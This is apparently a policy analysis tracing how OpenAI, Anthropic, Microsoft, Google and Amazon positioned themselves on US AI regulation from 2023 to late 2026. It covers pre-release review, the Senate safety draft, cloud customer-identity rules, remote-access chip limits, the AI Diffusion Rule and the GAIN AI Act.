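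The government published neither the criteria for a trusted partner nor a list of the models it intended to vet. The review was nominally voluntary, but OpenAI knew that refusing might have consequences, because the Commerce Department had used export-control law that same month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Critics compared the result to licensing without a law behind it. For developers it may be worse than licensing in one respect, because licence applicants know the conditions.

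Smith made that complaint to Nolan in July, calling the government's approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Smith accepted government review, believing that frontier models need assessment before release and that the government had been right to act on a security risk. The problem, in Smith's view, was that the government had only an export-control tool to act with. Smith wanted regulation to be light but strong enough to do what was necessary.

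Microsoft had reason to want predictability because it sells OpenAI's models and Claude on Azure, and a sudden withdrawal of either would leave its customers without a product. Smith told Nolan that foreign customers would not buy American services unless they were confident of continued supply. Clear rules for pre-release review would help a company that sells other developers' models abroad at least as much as they would help the developers. Smith's position was closer to the 2023 blueprint than anything in the a16z statement was, although he did not ask for licences.

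Other executives also called for a larger government role in AI that month. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led global watchdog, and Altman argued in the *Financial Times* that governments, not labs, should set the rules. Fast Company Middle East reports that Altman wanted a US-led forum to set safety standards and assess risks impartially. Under his proposal, countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

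Hassabis's proposal is weak evidence that Google is moving towards Anthropic's position. He had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency as early as 2023, when Google was telling the Commerce Department that it didn't want a Department of AI. He runs Google's frontier lab and may speak more for that business than for Google Cloud. There is no sign that Google's policy staff adopted the proposal.

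### Open-weight models

In the dispute over open-weight models that July, the labs' interests conflicted with those of the cloud companies more plainly than they had over licensing. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving policymakers similar warnings about powerful open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that once a model's weights are released, its developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI, which has released an open model itself, was more guarded. It called openness part of "democratizing access" but wanted it within a national framework, and has not explained how that would work.

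OpenAI also warned about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Trump administration officials had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models and selling the results cheaply. Supporters of open models feared that rules against distillation would turn into restrictions on all open-weight models, including independently built ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

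David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules made in the name of safety protect the largest companies. The labs do stand to gain from the scrutiny, but Amodei's point about irreversibility is still correct. Its importance depends on what the released model can do, and the US had no detailed safety standards for judging that.

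The partners have a commercial interest in open models, and Microsoft publicly supported open-source AI in its 2024 statement with a16z. If the partners were setting the labs' policy, OpenAI and Anthropic would likely have supported open models too, but they took the opposite position.

### The Senate draft

Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. The talks became more urgent in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

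Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported the main terms from unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of these risks. A later report, reproduced in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary could send in government auditors to test products and demand proof of reasonable precautions, though it was unclear what counted as reasonable.

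This falls between licensing and pre-release review. The draft, as reported, would apparently let a developer go ahead unless the government stepped in, so the government would have to act quickly and defend its decision before a judge. Stronger proposals now came from politicians, not the companies. Gold (2026) notes in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for the certification of new models. This is close to what Altman had recommended in 2023.

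OpenAI's public response was friendly but general. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation and preferred meaningful action to a perfect policy. He called several proposals in Congress serious but did not endorse this one. Gold also reported that frontier labs were commenting privately on the unpublished text, though what most of them asked for is unknown.

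Anthropic is the exception, though the evidence is thin. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays a report by Punchbowl, attributes a delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The company reportedly pushed for mandatory public disclosure of its systems' risks and opposed giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions against companies. The sources are anonymous and may have wanted someone to blame. The item appeared around late October. According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, a bill of Anthropic's own leaked at about that time and put the company on the defensive.

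If the Punchbowl report is accurate, both of Anthropic's demands fit its commercial interests, because disclosure costs it little compared with what a blocked release could cost. Anthropic could also have had principled doubts about giving a standing power to the same department after losing two models to a government order in June. Either way, the lab with the strongest reputation for supporting regulation resisted the part of the draft closest to licensing. Smith's statement in July that the government lacked the tools it needed suggests Microsoft was more comfortable with the idea than Anthropic, but no position on the draft itself was found for Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Google's silence is the most surprising of the three, because Reuters named it among the companies with the most advanced models and it would probably have had to comply.

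The bill ran into trouble well before Anthropic's reported objections. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns about the draft and wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would refuse to sign the bill. The negotiations had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In October Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as comprehensive. There is no sign that the three senators had introduced their bill by early December.

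On the day the standstill became public, Trump instead announced a voluntary accord with AI executives. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists signatories from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk, but nobody from Microsoft or Amazon. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later, and Amodei said at the White House that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

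In the table, "no position found" means that no public statement turned up, and the company may still have lobbied in private.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An agency that licenses models above a capability threshold (Altman's Senate testimony) | Voluntary federal testing (Meyer); against compulsory approval before release (Altman's Senate testimony) | National safety regulation, with no endorsement of the Senate draft (Gold) |
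| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and for data centres (*Governing AI*) | No renewed call for licences (Smith's Senate testimony) | Assessment before release under clear rules (Nolan); on the Senate draft, no position found |
| Anthropic | Reports to government on large training runs; disclosure of evaluations (comment to the Commerce Department) | Government security testing (Meyer); for SB 53 (Anthropic's endorsement) | Compulsory risk disclosure; reportedly against an ongoing injunction power (Newsquawk) |
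| Google | Existing regulators with help from NIST, no Department of AI (comment to the Commerce Department) | Federal rules for particular uses (Meyer); on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no position found | A US-led watchdog, proposed by Hassabis (Fast Company Middle East); voluntary audits (Rugaber and colleagues); on the Senate draft, no position found |
| Amazon | Voluntary testing (White House commitments); on licensing, no position found | Risk frameworks and incident reports in Europe (EU code of practice); on US rules, no position found | No position found |

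## Customer checks and remote access to cloud computing

In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft asked for customer checks as well as licences. It wanted the industry to know "the cloud, the customers and the content". Developers of powerful models would know which cloud hosted them. For sensitive uses, the developer, cloud provider or application maker that dealt directly with a customer would know the customer's identity. The public would be able to recognise AI-generated content by a label or other mark.

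Eight months later the Commerce Department proposed a duty that covered only the customers, and covered them much more thoroughly.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that such hackers can attack from one rented machine and quickly move to another, and that foreign resellers may not record who they are. Biden's order of October 2023 extended the effort to the training of large AI models.

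Under the proposed rule, archived by AGORA as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a cloud provider would first write a customer identification programme. Before opening an account, the provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. A Californian start-up with a French investor holding 30 percent would therefore be subject to the checks.

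The provider would collect the names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and telephone numbers of foreign customers and owners, and record the IP addresses they used and the date and time of each access. It could verify identities from documents or by other means, and would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. These requirements would also apply to free trials.

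Foreign resellers would need their own programmes, and the American provider would have to make sure they complied. If a reseller failed to fix a known problem, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. The law firm DWT points out that the government would have no direct way to enforce the rule against the reseller.

Under the last duty, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider would name the customer and estimate the number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and list any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed them. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later rules, so companies had to comment without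 knowing how many training runs they would have to report.

One of the text's worked examples resembles the labs' own partnerships: an American company invests in a foreign developer, paying partly in credits for its own cloud, and the developer is likely to use them to train a large model. The investor would have to report this. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside the example only because Anthropic is American.

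Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports. They would need a programme for detecting and stopping abuse, approved by the board or senior management. Commerce would also consider whether they cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry group that shared data on abuse. Hyperscalers would meet these conditions more easily than small hosting companies. Commerce described the market as dominated by four large providers (Federal Register, 2024).

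Each violation could bring a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could lead to 20 years in prison. Commerce could also order providers to restrict accounts from a particular country or person for up to a year at a time.

### What the companies told Commerce

Commerce had already received 21 comments on a preliminary notice in 2021, before the AI duties existed. It summarised them in the 2024 proposal without naming the companies. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but most expected them to be a burden, and some thought skilled attackers would evade them. Many wanted providers to be free to check risky customers more closely than others. Some warned that foreign customers might move to foreign clouds if Commerce could restrict whole countries. Commerce proposed a risk-based approach and offered the exemption.

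In April 2024 Microsoft commented under its own name and asked Commerce to narrow the data that providers would have to collect. This stopped short of a reversal, because the blueprint had tied customer checks to powerful models and sensitive uses, while the proposal applied to any foreigner who rented a server, even just to host a website. But Microsoft had made its offer before there was a draft rule, and it asked for limits once there was one. Its behavior is consistent with accepting cheap identity checks while worrying about losing foreign customers.

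Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have submitted their own comments on the 2024 proposal. Four trade associations commented: CCIA, NetChoice, BSA and the i2Coalition. Amazon and Google belonged to CCIA and NetChoice. When Commerce announced the proposal, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the implementation of Biden's order illegal and warned that the training reports could discourage international collaboration. His statement gives NetChoice's position, which may have been stronger or milder than Amazon's or Google's.

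The labs' silence is harder to explain, because the rule would have served their commercial interest. They may have thought it too minor to spend time on, or they may not have wanted to publicly support a duty that fell on their suppliers. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

As far as is known, Commerce never finalized the rule, which AGORA still listed as proposed in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, which remained in force. A later presidential notice on govinfo, the government's document archive, extended the emergency that the 2021 order relies on. The government could therefore revive the identity checks without a new law.

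### California's version

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, a provision that has attracted much less attention than the bill's rules for developers. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of networked machines that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and can be used to train AI. Reaching that speed at 16-bit precision takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

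An operator would have had duties whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. It would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- repeat the check each time a returning customer used that much computing power
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request
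- be able to shut down promptly the resources the customer was using to train or run models

Unlike the federal proposal, this applied to American customers. Amazon and Google would have had to check Anthropic as a customer and be able to shut down its work.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, asking for several amendments. One would have deleted the customer-check section, which Anthropic considered outside the scope of developer safety. The legislature kept the section, but Anthropic still gave the amended bill cautious approval in August.

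On customer checks, this is the clearest case of a lab asking for what would have suited its partners. Amazon and Google would have borne the cost of the duty, and Anthropic asked for it to be removed. But Anthropic also had its own reason to object, since few companies would want their suppliers to be legally required to be able to shut them down. Its stated reason is plausible too, because a duty on data centres fits awkwardly in a bill about how developers test their models. It is impossible to tell from the letter alone which of these motives lay behind the request. Anthropic later supported the bill with the section still in it, which suggests that the point was not very important to the company.

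OpenAI opposed SB 1047 as a whole but isn't known to have objected specifically to its cluster duties. California's later law, SB 53, omitted those duties.

### From identity checks to limits on access

Meanwhile the government's main concern had shifted from anonymous hackers to Chinese AI companies renting chips they could not buy. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced chips even outside the country, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated for exporters in May. A company in Shanghai could still rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia that someone else owned. BIS had advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export.

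The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to restrict remote access to cloud computing, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but the government never enforced it. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China required user lists and customer screening, but only for chips sold under it.

The Remote Access Security Act, a more direct approach in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could control remote access to chips as well as their shipment. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. Commerce would still have to decide which chip rentals needed a licence, since the bill itself would not ban any. The Senate is not known to have passed it, and none of the five companies has a known public position on it.

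The administration went ahead without the bill. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August 2026 that officials were drafting a rule, which took effect on 19 November. The rule avoids the gap in the law by controlling the chips rather than their rental. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how much computing power the data centre provides to companies from restricted countries such as China. The location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters also counts, so a Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

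Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers later changes of use, such as a data centre taking on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if the owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule therefore brings back customer checks through a different mechanism. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its requirement for "robust due diligence" by data centres, including on direct and indirect ownership. The 2024 proposal would have let a foreign company rent as much computing power as it liked, provided that the cloud company knew its identity and reported large training runs. Under the new rule, a provider that identifies a customer as Chinese may also have to refuse the business.

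It is unclear whether the rule covers Chinese customers of data centres in the US. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a data centre in Virginia that bought its chips in the US has exported nothing. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the licence requirement as covering any data centre, anywhere, but BIS presented the rule as a response to data centres in third countries. If the rule covers only data centres abroad, a hyperscaler could move some Chinese customers to its data centres in the US. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce the power to stop that as well.

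### How much computing power the rule allows

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The unit combines the speed of a chip with the precision of its arithmetic. Chips can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so a count of operations alone would make a chip look faster whenever it used cruder numbers. TPP corrects for this by multiplying the two:

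TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers, in bits

The legal definition counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one step and then doubles the result. Manufacturers already count that step as two operations, so their published speeds can be used without doubling. When a chip supports several precisions, the highest result applies. The speed must be the "dense" one. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed, usually twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip some zeros.

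Nvidia lists the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion dense. Multiplying the dense figure by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the limit by this TPP shows that a data centre can provide about 758 H100s before the licence requirement applies. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed, which is consistent with the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) naming it as an example of a chip below the January rule's ceiling of 21,000.

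| Nvidia chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | About 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The 200 B300 chips would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

A customer could do useful work with this much computing power but could not train a very large model quickly. At 16-bit precision, the limit equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the chips worked at 40 percent of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order and SB 53, would take more than ten years. Switching to 8-bit numbers would cut that to about five. The limit is less than a hundredth of the capacity at which SB 1047 would have treated a data centre as a computing cluster.

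Customers from the restricted countries seem to share one allowance at each data centre or group of linked ones. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the whole allowance would bring in about $17 million a year, very little for a site that may have cost billions. A hyperscaler with linked sites across Asia would therefore have to turn away most large Chinese customers, separate its sites or apply for licences.

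Cloud providers could keep some of their Chinese customers under the rule, because it exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. A Chinese retailer, for example, can still rent chips abroad to decide which shoes to show a customer. The exemption protects a good commercial use of the cloud and keeps the restriction on model developers, so both the hyperscalers and the labs have reason to like it.

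### The exclusion for American companies

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Officials consider chips sold to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted elsewhere. The exclusion for American recipients also covers companies with an American parent, and it depends on reports that Stan describes as monthly.

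The exclusion saves Microsoft, Amazon and Google paperwork and, more importantly, time. A cloud company that has to wait for a licence may have a finished building with no chips in it while a nearby American competitor is already renting out servers. Customers who need capacity soon will rent from the American company.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In 2023 and 2024 Amazon announced plans to invest $6.2 billion there, Microsoft $2.2 billion and Google $2 billion, together about a tenth of that total. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's plan runs to 2038 and local developers also build data centres for American tenants. Still, companies that will need licences probably own much of the Malaysian industry, and they compete with the hyperscalers.

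The exclusion doesn't exempt American cloud companies from the limit on Chinese customers. In Malaysia, such a company can receive chips without a licence for the destination but still need one because it serves Chinese customers. The rule takes some Chinese business away from the hyperscalers and, in five growing markets, slows down the companies that compete with them for other customers. Whether the hyperscalers gain overall depends on how much they were earning from Chinese AI developers abroad, which none of them publishes in any detail.

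### The response to the rule

None of the five companies is known to have reacted publicly to the November rule by early December 2026, but that is little evidence of their views. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment, so there was no earlier public docket like the one from 2024. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and companies often file close to the deadline.

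Companies that usually lobby Commerce over export rules may also have had less influence on this one, which BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule that it had not written. The companies did have about three months' warning from The Information's report. The hyperscalers would have wanted the exclusion for American companies, but that is no evidence that they asked for it, since an administration that promotes American technology abroad could have thought of it on its own.

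Morrison Foerster suggests another reason for caution. The rule contains what the firm calls "contestable" assertions about whether past arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal, so a cloud provider that protested loudly could draw attention to its own old contracts.

### Checks on the labs' own users

OpenAI and Anthropic have been more willing to check their own customers than to comment on checks by cloud providers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API access to its models from China. Microsoft did not follow, and told reporters that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, from data centres outside China.

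In April 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. That September Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by businesses based in China or another unsupported region, wherever they operated. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The November 2026 rule is also based on a company's ownership rather than its own location, but the test is where its ultimate parent is headquartered, not who holds a majority of the shares.

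Anthropic's ban is better evidence of its views than a policy paper would be, because the company gave up revenue when no law required it to. The ban also had a commercial side, since it hindered Chinese developers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have worried about competitors that train models on their outputs.

Because its check is voluntary, OpenAI can decide which documents to accept and can drop the check if it puts off too many developers. A legal duty would bring inspections and penalties. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have asked for a law requiring it to verify its own users. Microsoft proposed such a duty in 2023, which would have applied to both model developers and cloud providers when they sold powerful models for sensitive uses.

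| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Know the cloud, the customers and the content (blueprint) | Narrower data collection (comment to Commerce); kept OpenAI's models available to eligible Chinese customers | On the November 2026 rule, no position found |
| Amazon | No position found | No position of its own found; member of CCIA and NetChoice, which commented | On the November 2026 rule, no position found |
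| Google | No position found | No position of its own found; member of CCIA and NetChoice, which commented | On the November 2026 rule, no position found |
| OpenAI | No position found | On the federal proposal, no position found; blocked access from China to its own interface | Identity documents for some models; on the November 2026 rule, no position found |
| Anthropic | No position found | On the federal proposal, no position found; asked California to delete the cluster duties (letter to Wiener) | Barred majority Chinese-owned companies; on the November 2026 rule, no position found |

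## Export controls on AI chips

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep and tighten a chip rule that Google, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, wanted to loosen. By November, Anthropic was backing the same chip bill as Amazon and Microsoft. The companies' positions had barely changed, but the bill before Congress addressed a different issue from the rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

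The Biden administration released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. China could not legally buy the best American chips, but dealers in other countries were reselling them to Chinese buyers, and Chinese companies were renting them abroad. Washington had responded by requiring licences for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and negotiating over large sales one at a time. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes one such deal. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, stripped out its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The negotiations lasted months. Officials wanted standard terms instead, and sorted the world into three tiers:

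- Tier one was the US and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could put as many chips there as they liked.
- Tier two was most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia. These countries faced caps.
- Tier three was China, Russia and about twenty other countries, which could get almost no advanced chips, as before.

The caps were measured in total processing performance, the same unit as in the November 2026 rule on remote access. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) converts them into Nvidia H100 chips. A customer in a tier-two country could buy up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence. For larger orders, each country had a quota of 49,901 H100s for 2025 to 2027, which doubled if its government signed a security agreement with the US. Newer chips used up the quota faster, so it covered only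 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300s. A single cloud company could use up a country's quota by investing about $1 billion.

Large American cloud companies, like others with headquarters in tier one, could apply to become "universal validated end users". An approved company could ship chips to its own data centres in most tier-two countries without a licence for each sale, and those chips did not count towards the country's quota. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced computing power in tier one and no more than 7 percent in any single tier-two country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the US.

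A hyperscaler that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep 500,000 of them at home and could place up to 250,000 in tier-two countries, with no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. All Malaysian cloud companies without an approved status would have to share a national quota of 49,901, not counting small orders. Any hyperscaler with more than about 713,000 H100s could put more chips in Malaysia than that quota allows.

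The rule therefore limited how fast a hyperscaler could expand abroad, but it limited most of its foreign competitors more. Patel and colleagues expected the major American hyperscalers to stay comfortably within the percentages for several years, and called the result "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". The numbers are good evidence that those companies benefited, but not that they shaped the rule. To be approved, a company needed the agreement of four government departments, and it then had to meet strict security standards and report its stock of chips twice a year.

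### Anthropic against its partners

In January, Microsoft was "confident" that it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Six weeks later, with Trump in office, Brad Smith asked the new administration to change it. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), which Smith published on 27 February, calls for eliminating the "quantitative caps" and keeping the "qualitative security standards" for data centres.

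The two statements are compatible, since a company can comply with a rule it dislikes. But the limits were not going to stop Microsoft from building anything. More than half of the $80 billion it planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year was for the US. Smith said the problem was that customers in tier-two countries now doubted whether Microsoft could supply them in future and might turn to China. This worry is plausible because cloud customers sign up for years at a time.

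Security standards suited Microsoft for the same reason as the data centre licences it had proposed in 2023. Meyer notes that Microsoft hoped certified data centres would shut down a grey market of small providers in Asia and the Middle East that did not ask who was renting their servers. But Microsoft also wanted to end the country quotas, even though they hurt those providers too. If it had only wanted to hurt its rivals, it would have left the quotas alone and asked for relief from the percentage limits that applied to it.

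OpenAI took nearly the same position two weeks after Microsoft. In the company's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) proposed "maintaining the AI diffusion rule's three-tiered framework" but moving many more countries into tier one. Tier two would contain only countries that had failed to stop chips from reaching China. Lehane also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". This request appears among the measures for tier one, which had no country caps, so it would mainly have affected countries that moved up to that tier.

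OpenAI's position is so close to Microsoft's that Microsoft may have influenced it, but OpenAI had other reasons to want the same changes. In May 2025 it announced a large data centre project with G42 and Oracle in Abu Dhabi, and the rule placed the Emirates in tier two. Oracle was already OpenAI's partner in Stargate, a programme to build data centres in the US. Oracle was also one of the rule's fiercest opponents and, according to Carnegie Endowment, called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". If a supplier did influence OpenAI, Oracle is at least as likely as Microsoft to have done so.

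Google filed its submission on the same day as OpenAI, warning in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that the rule could harm American competitiveness by "imposing disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google also builds frontier models, but here it argued as a cloud company. It did not say which parts of the rule it wanted to change, and promised a fuller analysis by the 15 May comment deadline.

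No public statement by Amazon on the Diffusion Rule was found. The closest is the *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) from TechNet, a trade association whose members have included Amazon, though the letter is poor evidence of what Amazon itself wanted. TechNet wanted clear security standards in place of "arbitrary computing power thresholds", and agreements between governments that would let tier-two countries have more chips.

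Anthropic, by contrast, supported the rule. In January Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. In its submission on the Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) proposed lowering the number of chips that tier-two customers could buy without a licence. It repeated the request on 29 April in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), where it wrote that it "strongly supports" the rule. Under the existing limit, a smuggler could place several orders without a licence, each worth up to about $40 million. Anthropic also wanted more money for enforcement and opposed pausing the rule while the government considered changes, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips.

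The disagreement was clearest on where data centres should be built. Smith complained that the caps would stop American companies from building abroad, while Anthropic thought this was one of the rule's main benefits. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build on a large scale both at home and overseas, and that the "foreign compute caps" would help keep construction in the US.

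Anthropic rents most of its computers in the US, so it would gain commercially if chips intended for countries such as Malaysia went to US data centers instead. But the caps would also have left it fewer places to run Claude near its foreign customers. OpenAI asked for tight limits on China and loose ones almost everywhere else, which was closer to a lab's commercial interest.

Some of Anthropic's evidence was weak. To show how smugglers evade controls, it cited a woman who hid processors in a fake pregnancy belly, but the news story in its footnote is about Intel processors for ordinary computers. Another example involved 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost tens of thousands of dollars. The best example was a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. Anthropic linked the case to Nvidia chips for the Chinese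 lab DeepSeek. Nvidia publicly mocked the submission and accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales".

Anthropic also softened its position slightly between March and April. In its March submission, it proposed security agreements only as a condition for countries that wanted to host very large data centres. In its April comment, it suggested that countries with good security should be able to change tiers and obtain more chips, which is close to what OpenAI and TechNet had asked for. There is no sign that a partner prompted the change. Anthropic may have been trying to save a rule that was at risk.

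The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Google's promised analysis was not yet due. The Commerce Department later denied reports of a revival, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

The episode is fairly good evidence that Google did not control Anthropic's policy. Google had a clear commercial interest and stated it publicly, and Anthropic argued for the opposite six weeks later. But the rule was not yet costing Google much, so Google may not have thought the disagreement worth a private complaint.

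### The GAIN AI Act

The next proposal, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act), would have restricted chip sellers but not cloud companies. It would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), before Nvidia could get a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another "country of concern", it would have had to give public notice and offer the same chips to American buyers first. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one within 12 months.

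For example, if a Chinese company ordered 10,000 chips, Microsoft could buy them instead. If Microsoft did not want them but Amazon was still waiting for an earlier order of the same chip, Nvidia could not make the certification, and the sale to the Chinese company would fail.

The bill also exempted trusted American companies. A cloud provider that met conditions on security and ownership could send chips to its own data centres in other countries without getting a licence each time. The exemption resembled the approved status under the Diffusion Rule, but without that rule's national quotas.

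A lobbying fight over the bill was under way by September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quotes supporters' description of it as "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" to shortages. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed on 9 October. The House version had no such provision.

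In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill. The newspaper's sources said that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, which relays the story, also lists Anthropic as a supporter and says that Google and Meta had not commented. No position was found for OpenAI.

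Amazon's support is therefore less certain than Microsoft's. Outsiders cannot check the wording of a private message to Senate staff, and such a message does not commit the company to anything, though it may be more candid than a press release. Amazon also had a reason to keep its support private, because it buys large numbers of chips from Nvidia, which opposed the bill.

The supporters could back the rule for different reasons. Anthropic had argued all year that Chinese labs should have fewer chips, and a rule that put Chinese orders last would help achieve that. Microsoft and Amazon would get priority over Chinese cloud companies, which compete with them in Asia, and would find it easier to equip data centres abroad. Amazon also designs chips that compete with Nvidia's, so it stood to gain from anything that made Nvidia's business harder. Google relies more heavily on its own chips, which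 may be why it said less about priority for Nvidia's.

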